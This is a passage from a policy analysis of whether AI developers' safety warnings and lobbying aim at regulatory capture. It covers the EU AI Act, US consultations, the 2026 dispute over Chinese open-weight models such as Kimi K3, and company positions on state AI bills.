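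One of the experts' worries was that companies' voluntary safety policies would set the agenda for regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how that might happen. They borrow an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that the designers of file-sharing networks used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. A technology can help a company avoid an existing law, and Yew and Judge add that it can also influence future laws.

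Google's response to the draft EU AI Act in 2021 is an example of avoidance. Google wanted the EU to prioritize privacy-enhancing methods such as federated learning, in which users' own devices do part of the training and the raw data never reaches a central server. It then argued that developers using such methods could not give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft required.

Their main example of influence on future laws concerns evaluations, the tests developers use to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of "if-then commitments", in which the company promises to adopt matching safeguards if the tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. In their frameworks, OpenAI calls its evaluations "science-backed", and Anthropic says its own provide "strong evidence" of a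 model's skill.

When governments consider binding rules, the same companies emphasise that the tests are immature. In a 2023 consultation response, OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" and urged governments to help develop it. Amodei used the same word in 2024 when he wrote about SB 1047, a California safety bill that preceded SB 53, and he called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

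Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also help fund the research that is supposed to make the tests mature, through an AI Safety Fund that gives grants to outside researchers. Government institutes test models in partnership with developers, and the British institute often keeps its results confidential, citing security and intellectual property. Yew and Judge argue that this activity makes the voluntary frameworks look like scientific oversight. While lawmakers wait for the science, the companies choose the thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses one.

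The companies' two descriptions of the tests are less contradictory than they look, because a test can be good enough to guide a company that can revise it next month but still too crude to fix in a statute. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, in 2025, so it did not want lawmakers to wait forever. A company that asks for delay in good faith should be able to say what result would make the science ready, and its answer would be a better basis for judging the request than the word "nascent".

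Yew and Judge also point out that the promises required little at first. Anthropic assured customers in 2023 that its policy "will not alter current uses of Claude". In the terms of the CSET brief, this was at most an installment cost, which Anthropic would incur if a later model crossed a threshold.

Yew and Judge selected quotations and events to illustrate a mechanism, and didn't compare what lawmakers did with what they would have done otherwise. Their evidence shows that companies have argued against binding rules on the grounds that the science is immature, but not that any legislature dropped a requirement because of that argument. They don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere.

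### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

Companies lobbied over the treatment of open models in the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. In the examples that researchers give, they mostly lobbied in favour of open models. Google asked in 2021 for the law to make clear that open-source software was "out of scope". Yew and Judge note that the final Act does exempt open-source AI systems, except for high-risk systems and some other uses. Google DeepMind's chief was one of the three executives whom LeCun later accused of lobbying for regulatory capture. But Google's request predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what the company wanted once free models had begun to compete with paid ones.

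A researcher at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies tried to widen the open-source exemption and to raise the amount of computing power above which a model would count as advanced, so that fewer models would. Two experts separately mentioned Mistral, a French startup that publishes the weights of many of its models. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the Act.

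Companies had access to senior policymakers. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, according to a campaign group's figure that one interviewee cited. The figure combines firms that wanted opposite things, and it doesn't cover what they asked for.

Researchers can also compare early requests with the finished law. Lake (2026) does this in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University that compares submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the Act adopted four years later. This method can identify which ideas survived, but it can't easily distinguish ideas that survived because a company pressed for them from ideas that officials had favoured from the start.

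### What companies asked of the US government

The American government has held two consultations that bear on the accusation. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for views on models with widely available weights. According to *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024), the agency received 332 comments and came out in favour of open models that July, while recommending that the government build the capacity to respond if the risks changed. If closed developers asked for restrictions on their open-weight competitors, they did not persuade the NTIA.

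A year later the White House asked what should go into its AI Action Plan, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely, including those from 16 large companies. They also discarded 485 responses that had no usable policy content and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the rest. The model gave each response a main and a secondary outlook from a list of six. Safety advocates put catastrophic risks first, national security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset, and accelerationists often see regulation as a barrier to progress. The other three outlooks centre on openness, on fairness and accountability, and on civil liberties and public welfare.

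Carvão and colleagues found that the technology industry broadly wanted American leadership and little regulation. The frontier laboratories and internet platforms tended to be accelerationists. Advocacy for safety was largely absent, and Anthropic was the notable exception.

This counts somewhat against the competition reading for the industry as a whole. If companies warned of danger mainly to obtain burdensome rules, a request for advice on national policy was an obvious opportunity to do so. But the White House had already said it wanted to remove barriers to AI, so companies other than Anthropic may have thought warnings would be wasted or would annoy the officials reading them. Anthropic gave warnings anyway, which is slightly more likely if its people believe what they say, though a company that wanted to burden its rivals might have done the same.

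None of the six outlooks in the coding scheme is opposition to open weights. A company that asked for limits on open models could have been classed as a safety advocate or a national security hawk, depending on whether it wrote about accidents or about China. The instructions to the language model listed "containment" as a typical word for both groups. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85% of outlooks, but both could have made the same mistakes.

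*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the submissions with the finished plan using topic modelling, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur together. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Individuals had written more about AI's effects on people's lives, which the plan reflected less. The match with industry is weak evidence of influence, because the administration had set its direction before the companies replied. Topic modelling also may not distinguish opposing positions, since a letter demanding compulsory security tests and a letter opposing them may use much the same vocabulary.

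### Evidence in public comments

Companies might also influence regulators by controlling the evidence that reaches them. According to the theory of information capture, well-resourced firms submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets on AI, the public files of proposed rules and requests for information, that had all led to some published government response. They removed the shortest comments, mass mailings and duplicates, which reduced the total from 13,698 to 2,664.

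A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its work against documents they had coded by hand. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct. Controlling for comment length, the researchers estimated that a comment of typical length contained about four citations if it came from a business, about seven if it came from a trade association, and nine or ten if it came from a government body, civil society group or university. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

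Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work. They had also expected businesses to do this more, as the food industry had in an earlier study of public health consultations. A few organisations accounted for most self-citation. Just 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis (5%) produced 54.8% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures contradict a statement by Tran and colleagues that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of businesses' citations to their own papers, 64.1% were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

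Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Businesses did not supply more technical literature than other commenters, and they did not stand out for promoting their own. But Tran and colleagues believe that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. None of these appear in a docket, nor do private meetings in which a company tells officials what its next model will be able to do.

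The method has limits even within the comments. Holding length constant removes much of the volume that the theory is about, and businesses filed more comments than any other group. Websites were the most common kind of source, but Tran and colleagues don't know what was on them, so a company's technical report and a newspaper column could be counted the same way. A developer's most influential evidence may be uncited because only the developer has seen it. The business category also covers firms of every kind, so its averages describe OpenAI or Anthropic poorly.

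Tran and colleagues also did not measure any effect on the rules, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Even when an agency responds to a comment, the comment may not have influenced the rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments from well-resourced groups in order to reject them on the record.

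### Why these methods say little about motive

Interviews can reveal channels of influence that leave no public record, and documents can show what a company asked for and when. Together they can support a good account of how influence works. Motives are harder to establish, partly because companies write consultation responses knowing that officials, journalists and competitors will read them. A company that sincerely thinks a law is premature can send the same letter as one that simply dislikes the cost.

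Tran and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, since businesses cite little evidence themselves. But a firm might also cite little because its lawyers wrote the comment in a hurry, or because it expected its own experience to be persuasive.

The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues couldn't observe companies' motives any better, and they explained the same behaviour in different ways. One thought that some companies could be fully committed to protecting public safety. Another said that companies with selfish aims may co-opt the positions of companies that genuinely support regulation. The former congressional staffer observed that a company doesn't need to pay academics to change their minds, because it can fund those who already sincerely hold views that suit it. A researcher could detect this influence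 only by comparing the people the company funded with equally qualified people it turned down.

News reports cover some of what companies leave out of their submissions. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded news coverage of major international AI events for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and likened the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The resemblance is a reason for scrutiny, but the methods don't show whether a company believes its warnings, because a company that was right about a danger would probably also brief journalists, fund research and hire lobbyists.

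The amendments a company privately sends to legislators would be better evidence of its motives, because they show which duties it tried to remove and whether it tried to add any for its competitors.

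## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 a Chinese company released a cheap model that performed almost as well as the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights. Officials in Washington began to discuss restricting such models, which gave OpenAI and Anthropic their best opportunity yet to ask for rules against open-weight rivals. If the competition reading is right, we would expect both companies to have taken it. Reporters citing unnamed sources wrote that they did, but in public OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive said he opposed a ban.

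### Kimi K3 and Dean Ball's post

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it would release the weights on the 27th. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see) and cost roughly 40% less. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed both models overall, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind the leaders. But many customers don't need the most capable model, and they now had a cheaper one that they could soon run themselves.

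US officials had considered restricting Chinese models before K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left. Shortly before K3 appeared, a senior official again left open the possibility of executive action, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*.

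Within days of the release, Dean Ball posted a list of observations about K3 on X. Ball had helped to design the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He guessed that the administration would eventually see that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies that used Chinese open-weight models. In his view, this would not require a ban. Agencies could issue warnings that "needn't be that well justified," such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and banks and other regulated companies would avoid the models.

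Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, replied that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be completely unacceptable", according to it-daily's *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3*. On 19 July he wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition and had "laid their cards on the table". Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported Ball's answer that he had not been recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026) said that TechCrunch described him as retracting the claim.

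Ball worded the post as a prediction, so headlines saying he "demands" barriers were wrong. But parts of it read like advice. He explained how to frighten regulated firms without scaring off the large cloud companies, and called this "a happy middle ground".

The post is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives because, like the railroad lawyer's letter of 1892, it is only one insider's prediction. A company planning such a campaign would be unlikely to want an executive to describe it on X. Ball had also written in 2024, before he joined OpenAI, that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to release openly. He wrote in the X post that distillation could not explain away K3's performance, which weakened one of the main arguments for restricting it.

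### The threat of bans and the letter of 24 July

On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, and Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies.

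A ban on the models themselves would have been hard to enforce and perhaps unlawful. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that an Entity List designation restricts what Americans may supply to a company but doesn't stop anyone from downloading a file the company has published. The law that gives the president emergency economic powers exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government had stronger legal authority to restrict services and transactions, such as cloud hosting or its own purchases.

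Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run AI, led the opposition. On 24 July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by 25 organisations. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them, but argued that defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and said targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with any unlawful copying.

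Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted that none of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. Anthropic did not sign later either, but OpenAI and Google did over the following weekend, after their absence had become news. Amazon had joined by 28 July.

### What the companies sell and what they said

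Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that a company's business model can help predict its position. The table shows how well this worked for eight companies.

| Company | Main sources of revenue | Stake in open-weight models | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Cheap open models threaten its prices, and it had released none of its own | Did not sign; opposed a ban but asked for other controls |
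| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Faces the same threat, but has published an open-weight model | Signed late; reportedly lobbied for restrictions |
| Google | Advertising and cloud services | Sells closed models, publishes the open Gemma models, and hosts other developers' models | Signed late |
| Nvidia | Chips | Every widely used model adds demand for chips | Organised the letter |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Sells access to open models, and has invested heavily in OpenAI | Signed at the start |
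| Meta | Advertising | Publishes weights | Signed at the start |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud services | Earns money from hosting models, and is Anthropic's largest investor | Signed late |
| Replit | Software built on other companies' models | Cheaper models reduce its costs | Signed at the start |

Business interest predicts the first 25 signatures very well. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone would welcome it (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Nvidia had a further reason to oppose Anthropic, which wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China.

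Commercial interests explain OpenAI's signature less well, because cheap open models threaten its main source of income. Amazon's signature is also hard to explain this way. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Amazon signed although it is Anthropic's largest investor. Microsoft also signed, despite its investment in OpenAI. Anthropic's opposition to a ban is even harder to explain by commercial interests, since a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors.

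Each exception has a possible commercial explanation. Amazon and Microsoft may earn more from hosting many models than they would lose on their shares in a closed developer. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models a company may offer. The administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios wrote that restrictions could also make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might hurt the closed labs too.

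These explanations are plausible, but they weaken the theory. If self-interest explains why OpenAI signed but would have explained a refusal equally well, neither act is evidence of self-interest. The theory is more convincing for Nvidia and Replit, whose commercial interests clearly favored one side before they took a position.

### The reports of private lobbying

Much of the case against OpenAI and Anthropic rests on anonymous sources. The New York Times reported in late July that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs "or their allies" came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models, but did not say which labs.

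The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* was more specific. Its sources said the two companies wanted the administration's voluntary reviews of new models to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some of those competitors wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most capable models. Each group had a safety argument for the arrangement it wanted, which was also the one that would burden the other group more.

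Anthropic's federal disclosures show that it spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Such disclosures list the subjects discussed but not what the lobbyists asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and again outspent OpenAI.

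An OpenAI spokesperson said on the record that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that the company had not explained how open models would fit into such a framework. OpenAI had warned against distillation, yet it signed a letter defending it. The version Microsoft (2026) published in August kept that passage.

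If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's private lobbying conflicted with the letter it signed, though perhaps less than it appears, because the letter opposed "premature" and "sweeping" restrictions and left room for targeted ones. Anthropic's reported lobbying is more consistent with its public position, since it openly asked for measures against Chinese developers. The lobbying would contradict that position only if Anthropic had asked for a ban, which the published reports don't establish.

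Private lobbying helps distinguish sincere warnings from competitive ones only when a company asks for something different in private than in public, or for something with no plausible safety purpose. A request that Meta's most capable models face the same reviews as Claude meets neither condition. It would raise a rival's costs, but a company would also ask for it if it believed that capable models were dangerous whoever built them. In an interview for PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that the executives who had raised the alarm described their aim as a level playing field. The text of their proposals has not become public. It would show whether they had also tried to remove exemptions for open models too weak to be dangerous, which only a competitor would have reason to do.

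### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Amodei answered the accusations on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

The greater of the two fears he described was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger would not depend on whether the models had open weights or whether American businesses used them. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

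His lesser fear was that someone would use a capable model for a cyberattack or biological attack, or that the model would behave in ways nobody intended. He thought open weights could increase this risk because their developer can't monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

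The argument is sound against the ban that Amodei described, but slightly weaker against a ban on hosting. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs expensive hardware, so many people who wanted to misuse it would have to rent computers. If American cloud companies could not offer the model, those people would have to rent abroad or find their own hardware. This would hinder amateurs, but not a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group.

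Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- **Chip controls:** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other workarounds.
- **Action against distillation:** The government should deter Chinese companies from copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale.
- **Testing:** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

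He aimed the first two mainly at Chinese state power and the third at misuse. He agreed with much of the July letter, including its call for targeted measures against improper distillation. He rejected its claims about security, citing biology as a field where attackers might work much faster than defenders. He thought tests should settle whether open models were more dangerous.

The statement gives some support to the view that Anthropic's safety warnings are sincere, because Amodei publicly rejected a policy that would have helped his company and made it harder for Anthropic to ask for that policy later. But the sacrifice was modest, because he spoke after days of criticism and the ban he rejected faced serious legal and political obstacles. A company that wanted protection from Chinese models could have given up the ban and still hoped to get most of that protection from the other measures.

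### Would the proposals disable open models anyway?

Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, made this objection two days later, summarizing Amodei's position as opposing a ban on open models while asking the government to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* likewise accused Anthropic of trying to eliminate its main open-source competitors indirectly, but supported mandatory testing.

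Techdirt accepts that chip controls don't target a business model. They restrict all Chinese developers, whether or not they publish their weights, but not open-weight developers elsewhere, such as Meta and Mistral. The controls may even encourage openness. Ball attributed China's open-weight strategy partly to a shortage of computing power to serve customers, which gives companies a reason to let others run their models. But developers with fewer chips will also train weaker models, so American users would probably have less capable free models to choose from.

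Techdirt mainly objects to the action against distillation. A safety test would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, so the blog concludes that a crackdown "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. That is a good reply to Amodei's fear of misuse, but he proposed the measure mainly because he fears Chinese state power. An American safety test would never cover a model built in secret for the Chinese army. Techdirt should have asked how much of what Moonshot or Alibaba learns from Claude reaches the Chinese state.

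The effect would also depend on how much of Chinese models' capability comes from distillation, which is disputed. Anthropic has said three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thought Fable 5 had come out too recently to have had much influence. Mowshowitz thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it.

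The more distillation contributed to Chinese open models, the more stopping it would damage those models and the more it would help American security. Critics therefore can't easily argue that a crackdown would cripple China's open models yet leave China's abilities unchanged. Supporters can't present the measure as vital to security and only a minor inconvenience to competitors.

Amodei asked for "policy interventions to deter this behavior" without naming any, and the choice of intervention matters more than the principle of deterrence. The government could help American companies share information about fraudulent accounts, which would leave K3 available to everyone. It could also impose sanctions that forced American cloud companies to drop the model, which would come close to the ban that Amodei had rejected.

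Mandatory testing raises a similar difficulty. Open-weight developers can test a model before release as easily as closed ones can. Techdirt warned that legal compliance might still become too expensive for small companies, but Amodei's exemption for less capable models largely answers that concern. The exemption would not help developers of large open models, who might also find the tests harder to pass. If a model showed a dangerous ability, they could not rely on filters or monitoring, and would have to remove the ability or build safeguards that survive modification.

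Foreign developers could also refuse to take part. Moonshot did not submit K3 for the voluntary American review. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest, but he did not say what should happen to a capable model whose developer refuses. Just Security proposed keeping any untested model off the American market, which would ban K3 there if Moonshot refused testing. It pointed out that China already imposes a similar condition on foreign models, although China's tests concern political content.

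Techdirt's objection is therefore too broad as a claim about all open models. American and European developers could keep publishing weights under all three measures, although the largest might find the tests difficult. The objection is much stronger for the Chinese models that were putting pressure on Anthropic's prices in July 2026. Depending on enforcement, the three measures could make those models weaker, slower to appear or unavailable from American hosts. That would benefit Anthropic even if Amodei's only concern was the Chinese army.

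### The retreat and what followed

The administration backed away from the harshest options after the protests. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that Bessent, the White House chief of staff and the commerce secretary had spent weeks debating whether to intervene. Five sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive.

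The same report describes lobbying on the other side. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and secure their lead, so they developed a counter-argument in private messages, phone calls and video conferences. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role, while Anthropic declined to comment. The New York Times has a copyright lawsuit pending against OpenAI and Microsoft.

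In early August the administration settled its framework for reviewing advanced models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies could submit closed models voluntarily, and that the framework stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The White House did not plan to publish the document. If The Information's report on the lobbying was right, OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for wider coverage, but the framework centred on closed models like theirs.

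This outcome is evidence against capture by OpenAI and Anthropic. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that the companies' efforts moved policy away from the public interest, but on the central question policy moved towards their opponents' position. Nvidia and its allies lobbied with more visible success, but to prove capture by them, critics would still have to show that leaving Chinese open models alone harmed the public. Failed lobbying can still reveal a motive, so the episode is better evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic's influence than about their sincerity.

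Officials had also threatened to act against distillation. In an April memo, Kratsios had accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). During the July dispute, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency viewed Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, Axios reported. By mid-October, however, the government had neither put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation nor adopted a broad new policy against the practice (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

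Meanwhile, Zhou reports that in October Anthropic limited customers' ability to edit conversation histories, introduced a system to detect bulk copying, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic said these steps cut the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, but also reduced its revenue and caused some disruption to legitimate users. Stout had argued in July that the company selling access is best placed to stop distillation, because it can see the accounts, payments and patterns of questions. If Anthropic's figures are right, they weaken the case for sanctions. Anthropic had already addressed this point by urging other providers to adopt similar defences, since copiers would otherwise move to the least protected service.

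Restrictions on the government's own use of Chinese models went further. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the open letter, but the government did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

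Congress was considering wider limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern", or buying software that relies on those models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models from ten Chinese companies, and models substantially derived from them, out of the Defense Department. Zhou expected such measures to discourage government contractors and regulated companies from using Chinese models even where the law allowed it. Ball had predicted roughly this effect, but he expected agencies to achieve it through vague warnings rather than formal measures like the DeepSeek order and the two bills.

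Of Amodei's three proposals, chip controls had made the clearest progress by late 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, to curb Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify the end users, and that chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. Days earlier, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Investigators suspect that executive's former company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American businesses could still download and use Chinese open-weight models.

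## Bills the companies backed, opposed and drafted

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its rules were weaker than those Anthropic had proposed in public. The bill would also have made it harder to block any dangerous model, open or closed, than the leading bill in Congress would have. On earlier bills, too, the large developers usually sought lighter requirements, even when heavier ones might have hurt open-weight rivals more.

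### State bills from 2024 to 2026

California's SB 1047 resembled the kind of law that LeCun and Ng had accused closed developers of wanting. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Open-weight developers protested that they couldn't switch off copies on other people's computers, so the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Meta still objected that a court might hold it responsible for what others did with its models.

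OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, though both sold closed models. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to remove the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before harm occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The table shows the companies' positions on SB 1047 and four later bills. A dash means that a company's position is not established.

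| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024): safety plans, shutdown ability, lawsuits | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, California (law, 2025): published safety plans, incident reports | Had not endorsed it when Anthropic did; later cited its work on it | Endorsed | Had not endorsed it when Anthropic did | Had not endorsed it when Anthropic did |
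| RAISE Act, New York (law, 2025): similar to SB 53 in its final form | Supported the final version | Supported the final version | – | – |
| SB 3444, Illinois (proposed 2026): protection from liability for catastrophes | Backed | Opposed | – | – |
| SB 3261, Illinois (proposed 2026): safety and child protection plans, incident reports | – | Backed | – | – |

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits poorly with the view that AI companies issue safety warnings to hurt competitors. OpenAI may still have wanted to burden open models, but opposed the bill because it thought the lawsuits threatened it as much as Meta. If so, it wanted to avoid regulation more than it wanted to burden open models.

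SB 53 required much less. On 8 September 2025, Perlo (2025) reported for NBC News that Anthropic had become the first major technology company to endorse it. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among those with similar policies. It also praised the exemptions for startups.

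The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had suspected companies of wanting this kind of law, one that copies what they already do. Such a law requires little change from its supporters, so endorsing it is weak evidence of sincerity. It also does little to hamper rivals that already follow the same practices or are exempt. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals up to June 2026 had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

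OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides in Illinois. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability when their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing the plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, called this approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

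SB 3444 fits the view that OpenAI wants less regulation much better than the view that it wants to hold back competitors. Protection from liability helps developers most when they can't see how people use their models, so the bill would have helped a large open-weight developer at least as much as OpenAI.

Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card", although the bill would have protected Anthropic too. It supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. A company that only wanted fewer obligations would have kept quiet about SB 3444. But Anthropic had little to lose by opposing the bill, which experts told Munis was unlikely to pass, and could embarrass a competitor.

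### Who Anthropic's thresholds would cover

Anthropic set out what it wanted from Congress in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026. The duties that Anthropic (2026) proposes there apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

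Neither condition mentions open weights. The effect on open models depends on the size of the company that makes them, as three cases show.

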